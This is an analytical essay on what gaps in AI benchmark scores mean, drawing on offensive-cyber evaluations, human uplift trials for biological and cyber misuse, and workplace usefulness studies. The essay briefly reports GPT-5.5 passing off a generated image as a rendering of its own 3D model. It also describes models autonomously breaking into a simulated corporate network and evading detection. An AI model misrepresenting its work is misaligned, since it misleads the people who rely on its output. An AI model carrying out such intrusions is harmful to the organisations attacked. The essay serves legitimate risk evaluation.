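The long scenarios come from a private benchmark described in Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*. Each scenario is modelled on real incidents and set in a new simulated organisation. It has several possible routes, monitoring tools that react to the intruder and simulated employees whom the model may try to deceive. Irregular says models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, choose between routes or recover from their own mistakes.

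The two models may not have faced exactly the same tasks. Irregular's earlier report, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, gives Sol 28% on 11 long scenarios, whereas the later report has 10. The earlier report also gives Sol higher averages on the short challenges, at 98%, 91% and 56%. Against those figures, Astra leads by 2 points in network attacks and 9 in finding and exploiting flaws, and trails by 4 in avoiding detection. Its lead on the long scenarios barely changes, from 32 points to 31. The contrast between short and long tasks therefore holds with either set of figures, but the exact gaps on the short challenges are unreliable.

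Counting a challenge as solved after a single success would hide the improvement. By that measure, Sol had solved all 22 short challenges in the earlier report, and Astra solved 20 of 22.

Ten scenarios is also a very small sample. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of the gap on the long scenarios could be as high as 16 points, so the 32-point lead is at least about two standard errors. The improvement is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 32 points. The best evidence for an improvement comes from Irregular's third test, FrontierCyber, in which a model must break into current commercial software and hardware with no deliberately planted flaw. Irregular confirms that both models took the same version of this test. Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges, and Astra solved 86.

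Simple compounding explains only part of these results. Astra never failed at two of the three kinds of short challenge, so the formula predicts that it would never fail at a chain of them, but it failed 41% of the time on the long scenarios. Avoiding detection may account for many of these failures, since one such step at 52% would roughly halve the completion rate. The rest may come from planning and recovery, which short challenges hardly test.

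### Zero Energy

The same two models differed even more on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Zero Energy has stronger defences than "The Last Ones" and, unlike that range, has no planted route for the attacker to find. The model is told only to take administrator control of the research part of the network.

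GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

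Both Astra models had perfect scores, so the range can't show which is more reliable. The Wilson intervals run from 76% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and from 74% to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Two models with the same score can therefore differ by a factor of two and a half in the cost of a successful attack.

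Steady gains in step accuracy compound over a long task, and can take a model from no successes to success on every attempt. But AISI also saw behaviour it had not seen on any earlier range. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This suggests Astra could do something the task required that Sol could not, but we would have to compare where Sol's attempts stopped to know.

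### What the ranges leave out

All 23 successes took place on one network, so they are weak evidence about others. That network also had a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the machines outside them. This removed part of the task that AISI had intended.

Several other conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a careful organisation. AISI had switched off some Windows protections as well as the models' safeguards, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Automated software guarded the individual machines, but no security team, human or AI, watched for intruders and responded. Zero Energy therefore fills only part of the gap AISI described in July, when its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts.

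The network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old, forgotten systems that many companies have. A real company might be harder to break into because its cloud provider has better security, or easier because an employee hands over a password. AISI also notes that better harnesses, larger budgets or a human guide could improve the results.

Active defenders add another risk of failure to every step. Suppose they have a 2% chance of catching the intruder at each of 32 steps. The models with 97% and 99% accuracy would then finish the task undetected 20% and 38% of the time, compared with 38% and 72% on an unguarded network. With a 10% chance per step, the figures fall to 1.3% and 2.5%. The better model is still almost twice as likely to succeed, but the gap is little more than one percentage point.

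Irregular's results suggest that this matters for Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, because Astra improved at nearly everything except avoiding detection. Irregular also found that neither model solved any of FrontierCyber's hardest challenges, and that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. A median attack of 15.4 hours would give a round-the-clock security team time to notice it, but Astra's fastest run took only 5 hours and 18 minutes.

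At most, therefore, Zero Energy supports the conclusion that a model can now carry out an entire attack alone, for a few hundred dollars, on a network that has good automatic defences but nobody monitoring it. AISI did not measure how much the same models would help a human attacker.

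## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

AISI's cyber ranges test what a model can do alone, but the danger also depends on what people can do with its help. In a biology laboratory someone still has to handle the cells, and many would-be hackers use a model only as an adviser. Uplift trials measure how much a model helps by having some people attempt a task with one and others attempt it without. These trials resemble real misuse more closely than any benchmark does, but they are slow and expensive, and the main trials of dangerous skills have been far too small to detect a difference between two similar models.

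### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about and randomly assign them to two groups, so that any difference in talent or motivation between the groups is due to chance. The control group may use whatever an attacker would have anyway, which usually means the internet with AI tools blocked. The other group also gets a model. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders judge the results without knowing who was in which group. The researchers report uplift as either the difference between the groups' success rates or their ratio.

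An internet-only control group shows how much AI helps in total. Researchers have to give an older model to a second group to find out whether a new model helps more. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the model alone on the same task. If it does as well alone as with a person, the person is only passing on its answers.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so trials use substitutes, such as growing a harmless virus, breaking into a practice network or writing a plan for experts to grade. Written plans are the cheapest to test, but the graders have to guess whether a plan would work.

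For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such trials or were running one. The interviewees' main difficulty was that AI changes faster than a trial can finish. Companies update a model halfway through, people in the control group use AI in daily life, and participants get better at using it. The 16 trials they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

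### Why ratios mislead when few people succeed

Suppose 1 of 100 people succeeds without a model and 5 of 100 succeed with one. The ratio of the success rates is 5, and the difference is four percentage points. If one more person in the control group had succeeded, the ratio would have halved to 2.5, while the difference would have fallen to three points. A model that raises success from 40% to 80% has a ratio of only 2, but it adds 40 successes per 100 people instead of four.

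The ratio is infinite if nobody in the control group succeeds, which can happen by luck. If the model were useless and only one person across two equal groups succeeded, that person would be in the model group half the time. A control group of 76 people with no successes is also consistent with a true success rate of almost 5%.

The higher the control group's score, the smaller the largest possible ratio. A percentage score can't exceed 100%, so if the control group averages more than 20%, even a perfect model can't produce a fivefold uplift. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the number of people who succeeded in each group.

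### Novices in a real laboratory

The largest public trial in a biology laboratory ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on harmless tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

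The researchers gave the participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Of the 153 participants, 76 could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned them to groups.

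The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people who could use models succeeded at all three, compared with five who could not use them.

| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
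| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Accurate pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these results is statistically significant. The interval for the main outcome runs from a reduction of three quarters to more than a doubling. It excludes a fivefold uplift, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety. The trial is therefore evidence against very large effects, at least for these models and novices, but it doesn't rule out moderate ones.

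The clearest sign that models helped was in growing cells. Participants with models succeeded about six days sooner on average (95% interval 1 to 11 days). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without (p = 0.025). This second result is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests, because the test was one-sided and was one of several. Dividing the 5% significance threshold among the four tasks after pipetting would lower it to 1.25%, which the result doesn't meet.

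Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished the harder tasks. A modest benefit is the most likely explanation of the data, but it is still plausible that AI didn't help.

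### Finished tasks and partial progress

When few people finish, a count of successes treats someone who failed at the last step in the same way as someone who never started. Hong and colleagues had therefore registered an intermediate milestone for each task, such as keeping cells healthy through one round of growth instead of three:

| Milestone | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
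|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 64.5% | 75.3% | 1.17 (0.95 to 1.46) |
| Assembling DNA | 23.7% | 28.6% | 1.21 (0.71 to 2.06) |
| Producing a virus | 13.2% | 13.0% | 0.99 (0.44 to 2.19) |
| Measuring RNA | 9.2% | 18.2% | 1.97 (0.87 to 4.55) |

In DNA assembly, people with models did better on the milestones but not on the number of finished tasks. In virus production, they did better on finished tasks but not on the milestone, because the milestone turned out to be harder to meet than the final standard. More people with models met the final standard than met the milestone, which measured something different. The researchers had also lowered the final standard before learning who was in which group, because the original was unrealistic with the materials provided.

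The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The group with models had a higher completion rate than the group without on every step except the last one in DNA assembly. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. The results for the individual steps are not independent evidence, because they come from the same people and anyone who reached a late step had already completed the earlier ones.

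As in tests of models alone, partial progress can show that success is getting closer, but it is a poor measure of present danger if people keep getting stuck at the same later step. In DNA assembly, participants with access to models requested materials sooner, but they didn't request the correct ones any sooner, because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents.

### Trials of written plans

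Most other biology trials stop at a written plan. In an early OpenAI study from 2024, 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students worked on the stages of creating a biological threat, with or without GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

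In 2025 Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), the groups had only 8 to 10 members, whom Anthropic hired through two contractors, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

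Based on rough estimates at the time, Anthropic considered a total uplift of five times or more a significant additional risk, and 2.8 times or less acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but close enough that the company strengthened its safeguards as a precaution, which was reasonable given how small the trial groups were.

The trial is weaker evidence about the gap between the two models. If the control group averaged 25%, for instance, the ratios would correspond to scores of about 63% and 42%. With nine people in each group, a statistical test would usually detect that 21-point gap only if individual scores had a standard deviation below about 16 points.

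Anthropic later ran trials with more expert participants. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 with specialists on a virology task and found an uplift of 1.97. In a 2026 trial with 33 biologists, those using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 for the internet-only group. The ratio of these scores is 1.73, lower than for the older and weaker Opus 4.5. Ratios from trials with different people, tasks and controls can't be compared, so the lower ratio doesn't show that Mythos Preview helps experts less.

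Amazon ran a much larger trial of an unreleased model. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked 527 people with a little relevant education to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in invented scenarios. One group worked with the model from the start. A second used only the internet. A third used only the internet on the first day, then revised its plans with the model on the second day.

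The researchers defined "material" uplift in advance. At least one measure of plan quality had to rise by a tenth of its scale or more, and the rise had to be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. It also had to appear both in plans written with the model from scratch and in plans revised with it. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological ones showed the least uplift. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its content filters, and a repeat test found no material uplift.

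This strict rule makes false alarms rare, but the correction and the need to succeed on two comparisons both make it more likely to miss real uplift. The revision test, however, could overstate uplift, because no group spent a second day revising without the model and some of the improvement may have come from the extra day.

The most recent example, from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), compares two models directly. Twenty people without science degrees had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a pandemic influenza virus. Ten used Reflection's Beam and ten used Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, more than 16 times as high. But nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.

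The models' benchmark scores don't show which model is more helpful. Beam led by 1.6 points on a text-only version of the Virology Capabilities Test and by one point on a test about human pathogens, but trailed by about ten points on two tests of broader biology. In a separate test, it also refused dangerous requests far more often than Kimi K3, so any real difference in the trial may come from refusals rather than knowledge.

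Reflection AI acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant, but concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion either, because it had no internet-only group for comparison. Also, with only one or two successes in ten, the true share of people who would get a plan started could easily be a third.

### Cyberattacks by people with little skill

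AISI commissioned a similar trial in cybersecurity from RAND, a US research organisation. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Some were novices and others had technical skills, but none was an expert hacker. Half had access to models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every participant attempted three chains of challenges, each covering a complete attack.

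On the easiest chain, AI raised the novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and the technical participants' by 5. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant. If there were about as many novices as technical participants, each comparison had roughly 39 people per group, and the 95% interval for the 18-point uplift is about ±20 points. The interval for the 13-point difference between the two uplifts would be about ±30, so the trial offers little evidence that novices gained more.

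AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and suggest that a model gives beginners some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences weren't statistically significant either. Comparing only finishers can also mislead, because AI may change who finishes. The model refused requests from half of the people with AI, and two fifths of those people needed at least three follow-up requests, so AI might have helped more with fewer refusals.

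A few months later, the same team gave the challenges to newer models, Sonnet and Opus 4.6. They ran the models in Claude Code, which lets a model run commands itself instead of only giving advice. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

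This test used models alone, with no group of novices, so it doesn't measure uplift. One model also saved time by building on what another had already done to the target, so at least one result looks slightly better than it should. Even so, a person who can install Claude Code can now do what almost nobody in the trial could. The practice systems had no active defenders, but neither did the ones in the original trial.

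### Why uplift can be flat and then steep

The harder chains show how uplift can stay near zero and then rise suddenly. Suppose a novice has to get past four obstacles to finish a task, and has a 10% chance of getting past each one without help and a 90% chance with good help.

| Obstacles the model helps with | Chance of finishing | Expected finishers among 75 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.01 |
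| One | 0.09% | 0.07 |
| Two | 0.8% | 0.6 |
| Three | 7% | 5 |
| Four | 66% | 49 |

Each improvement multiplies the chance of finishing by nine. A trial with 75 people per group would still probably have no successes after the first two improvements, and only a handful after the third. The fourth would then appear to create the ability from nothing. If an older model helps with three obstacles and a newer one with all four, their benchmark scores may differ by only a point or two.

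People also differ in which obstacles they have already overcome. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that someone with basic university training in biology may gain more than a complete novice, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts gained more than students in OpenAI's study, while novices gained more than technical participants in RAND's, but both differences could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience affected how much a model helped people grow cells, the only task with enough successes to check. A model that helps with one more obstacle might therefore be no use to novices, who still face others, but help a graduate student a great deal if that was the only obstacle left.

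Researchers can use records of where people got stuck to anticipate such a jump. In the laboratory trial, people got stuck on DNA assembly, which is partly a computer task, and models have become much better at related computer tasks. The review reports that AI agents now outperform the median expert at designing DNA fragments. Newer models might therefore get more people past this step. But few participants in either group produced a virus, so another obstacle could still stop most of them.

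### How many people a trial needs

The formula for the size of a benchmark also works for people. To have an 80% chance of telling a success rate p₁ from a success rate p₂, each group needs about

n = 2.8² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. For 10% and 20%, this is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or 196.

| Success rates to tell apart | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 40% | about 30 |
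| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| 18% and 20% | about 6,000 |

If 10% of the control group succeed in a trial of 150 people, with 75 in each group, the model has to raise success to about 27% for the trial to detect the effect reliably. The last row of the table compares two similar models, one that raises success to 18% and one that raises it to 20%. Detecting that difference reliably would take 12,000 novices. If each spent as long in the laboratory as Hong and colleagues allowed, they would spend nearly two million hours there in total.

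Hong and colleagues planned for a much larger effect, expecting 19% of the control group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks. A separate panel of experts and forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Given the control group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (to a rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

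Researchers can learn more from a small trial by grading partial progress or by testing the same people with and without a model. But people learn from their first attempt, so the order of the two tests matters, and a plan with a higher grade may not be more likely to succeed. To support a claim that a model is safe, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. Ruling out such effects is a more realistic aim for a trial of 150 people than ranking two models.

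### Two readings of the evidence

Models beat expert virologists on written tests, yet barely changed what novices achieved in a laboratory. One explanation is that the tests overstate the danger. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Laboratory work also involves skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. By the end, participants with models thought AI had been less helpful than they had in the second week, while those without models had become more convinced that it would have helped.

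Results from other trials fit this explanation. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a study in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet, a far larger effect than in the laboratory. In Amazon's trial, graders rated 19% to 69% of the model's assistance as at least equal to an expert's, depending on the type of weapon, but found that it led to materially better plans for only one type.

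The trials may instead understate the danger, because they are small and soon out of date. The laboratory trial was small enough that it would usually have missed moderate uplift. Its participants got access to GPT-5 only after six weeks, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. Many participants also used the models poorly. Two fifths never uploaded a photograph of their work, although models can often diagnose a problem from one. The models might have helped participants more if they had been better trained to use them, or if the software had prompted them for the right information.

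Those who trust the trials can reply that real novices use models poorly too. Participants who used AI more heavily or uploaded more images were not significantly more successful at growing cells, but these comparisons are weak because people who are struggling may ask for more help. The forecasts are better evidence for the sceptics, because the experts and forecasters expected five times as many participants with models to finish as actually did.

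In cybersecurity, the second explanation is now better supported. The 2026 agents took over the work that RAND's participants couldn't do, so a novice's lack of skill no longer protects a poorly defended system. The same shift can't happen as quickly in a laboratory where a person does the work by hand. The laboratory trial is still good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't give novices an enormous advantage, but it is much weaker evidence about models released more than a year later. Reflection AI says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

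Because trials take months, Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores. They would use past trials to fit a formula that adds up weighted benchmark scores, then use it to estimate each new model's uplift. Researchers would run a human trial only as a spot check or when the prediction was alarming. The formula would convert a small score gap into an estimated difference in uplift, but fitting it requires many comparable trials, and the existing ones differ in almost every respect. It would also predict that uplift grows steadily as scores rise, so it would miss the jump that occurs when a model becomes able to help people past the last obstacle.

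## Score gaps and usefulness at work

Researchers can't watch criminals use AI models, so misuse trials rely on substitutes. Ordinary work is easier to observe. Researchers can record whether a client accepts a drawing or how long a programmer takes to finish a task. These results help check whether a gap between two models' benchmark scores predicts a gap in usefulness. The model with the higher scores is usually more useful, but the size of the score gap is a poor guide to how much more useful it is.

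### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, mostly bought from professionals on Upwork. The projects include architectural drawings, product animations, music and data analysis. They took the professionals an average of 29 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of $633 (median $200).

An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and submits its work once. Three evaluators compare it with the professional's work and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when almost everything fails. Two people who each rejected 97% of the work at random would agree about as often.

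In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. GPT-5 completed four and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed two. These rates were too close to zero to distinguish the models well, so evaluators also compared pairs of AI submissions directly. On the resulting scale, Manus would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro about 64% of the time.

Poor test conditions probably lowered these first scores. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. Even after the testers fixed this, Opus 4.5 scored only 4%. By mid-2026 the testers allowed 24 hours and had added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5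 under these conditions.

Newer models have exceeded all these figures. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, lists scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### The same models on other benchmarks

The same page lists the models' scores on tests of coding, expert knowledge and computer use:

| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
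|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 49.1% | 45.5% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 69.9% | 62.3% | 65.5% | 56.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 74.2% | 67.7% | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| AA-Briefcase (knowledge work) | 66.1% | 61.2% | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| OSWorld 2.1 (computer use) | 89.3% | 87.2% | 79.5% | 83.5% |
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% | 17.9% |

Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 2 to 8 points on the first five benchmarks and by 20 on the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance work. With 240 projects, the 20-point lead is almost five standard errors, so chance can't explain it. In log-odds, it is still almost three times the largest of the other five leads, so the shape of the percentage scale can't explain it either.

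Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra show the opposite pattern. Opus 5.5 leads by 8 to 11 points on the exam, knowledge work and computer use, but by only half a point, or one project, on freelance work. The coding tests were a better guide to the freelance results here, and FrontierCode ranks all four models in the same order as the Remote Labor Index. With only four models, that match could easily be a coincidence.

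The scores from June show a similar mismatch. The Decoder reported SWE-Bench Pro scores of 80.3% for Fable 5, 69.2% for Opus 4.8 and 58.6% for GPT-5.5, so each model led the next by about 11 points. On the Remote Labor Index, the corresponding leads were 7.5 points and 2 points. The 2-point lead is a difference of only five projects, which is well within chance. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because its tokens cost more.

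A model that completes 41% of these projects still isn't equal to an employee. Brand and Burnham point out that each project comes with complete instructions and requires no conversation with the client or knowledge of a company. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its index of general capability.

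### Programmers with and without AI

An early trial found that AI made experienced programmers slower. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. With AI, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, tasks took 19% longer (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they thought it had saved 20%.

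Newer models have probably reversed this result, but nobody knows by how much. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for ten developers from the first trial (interval 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant. The trial also missed some of the work where AI helps most, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. METR considers the estimates a likely lower bound on the time saved and is redesigning the study.

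Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's own estimates, which were badly wrong in the first trial. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

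Unlike these studies, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that compares two models. Researchers randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a script for training AI models. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5's automation rate was nearly four times that of Opus 4.6, though the test conditions had improved in between. The pilot's single task can't establish a general ratio, but its design suits a buyer choosing between two models and doesn't require anyone to work without AI.

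### Code that passes tests but not review

An employer may also send back work that passes a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified counts a software repair as successful if it passes automatic tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a software project, to review 296 AI-written repairs for 95 issues in three projects. It did not tell them who or what had written each repair.

Maintainers can be harsh or inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already adopted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI repairs that passed the tests. The adjusted acceptance rates averaged 24 points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

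The gaps between models' test scores were also misleading. Claude Opus 4 passed on 60 of the 95 issues and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's work, because much of its improvement was code that worked but was badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more issues than Opus 4, but it improved mainly in code quality, which the tests don't measure. GPT-5 passed on 61 issues, but its code was substantially worse than the Anthropic models' code.

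The newest model in the study was Sonnet 4.5, so these acceptance rates are probably too low for the models of late 2026. Unlike human programmers, the models had no chance to revise their work after criticism. OpenAI notes that automatic tests can also reject valid fixes, but METR found this on only one of the 27 issues it checked.

### When checking pays

An employer who can't trust a model's work has to pay someone to check it. A small gap in reliability can determine whether checking is worth the money. Suppose a company uses AI to process insurance claims. Checking a claim takes ten minutes, costs $8, and finds every error. Correcting an error costs $20, while missing one costs $120.

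| Share of claims the model gets right | Average cost with checking | Average cost without checking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $8 + 0.10 × $20 = $10.00 | 0.10 × $120 = $12.00 | Check |
| 94% | $8 + 0.06 × $20 = $9.20 | 0.06 × $120 = $7.20 | Don't check |

Checking saves money if the error rate is above $8 / ($120 − $20), or 8%. The weaker model's error rate is above 8% and the better model's is below it. Switching to the better model and dropping the checks saves the company $2.80 per claim, and 167 hours of work per thousand claims. Each extra percentage point of reliability saves 20 cents per claim below 92% and $1.20 above it. Customers may be worse off, because 60 errors per thousand claims now reach them, while the checkers used to catch every error.

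If an uncaught error costs $10,000, checking claims saves money unless the model gets more than 99.9% of them right. So the company would check both models' work, and the better model would save it only 80 cents per claim. A four-point gap can therefore change how a company works or make almost no difference, depending on what a mistake costs.

Using another AI to check the work is cheaper but can be unreliable. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older AI models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as many as human evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own crude 3D model, which a checker would notice only by opening the model file.

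### Whole jobs, price and speed

A client who orders an eight-minute video can't use eight seconds of it. In the first tests for the Remote Labor Index, 36% of submissions were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. As with long tasks, models can therefore improve steadily for months before their scores rise, and the rise can then look sudden. This may partly explain Fable 5.2's jump. The mid-2026 models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer, so length alone doesn't explain which projects fail.

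Usefulness can also level off because a model speeds up only part of a job. If coding takes 60% of a programmer's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job takes 0.40 + 0.60 / 8 = 47.5% as long, so the programmer works 2.1 times as fast. A model that doubles coding speed again raises this only to 2.3 times, and even instant coding would raise it only to 2.5.

Measures of output show the same pattern. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code but didn't release as much new software.

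Price can matter more than a small lead in score. On CursorBench, a coding test, Opus 5 solved 70% of tasks at $8.23 per task and Fable 5 solved 70.5% at $17.32, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Switching from Opus 5 to Fable 5 would cost about $1,800 for each additional task solved. Few employers would pay that unless a failure was very expensive.

A faster model can be much more useful than its score suggests. In simulations by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Astra's score is only about seven points higher, but it completes about twice as many tasks per hour.

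### What carries over to misuse

Criminals also weigh costs against success rates, but they can often tolerate failures that would ruin an employer. Suppose each attempt at a fraud costs $1 and each success brings in $100. The fraud is profitable if more than 1% of attempts succeed. A model that raises the success rate from 0.5% to 2% turns an average loss of 50 cents per attempt into an average profit of $1. No employer would use a model that fails 98% of the time. For this kind of crime, the dangerous gaps may therefore be between low-scoring models that still look useless for work.

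Criminals may also have lower standards. METR's maintainers rejected much of the AI code because it was badly written, but malicious code only has to work. An automatic test may therefore measure a model's usefulness to a hacker better than its usefulness to an employer. Hackers can often see whether an attack has worked, so checking takes little effort.

None of this applies to someone who gets only one chance and so may need a more reliable model than most employers do. A novice in a laboratory also can't check a model's advice as an experienced professional could, or openly hire someone who can.

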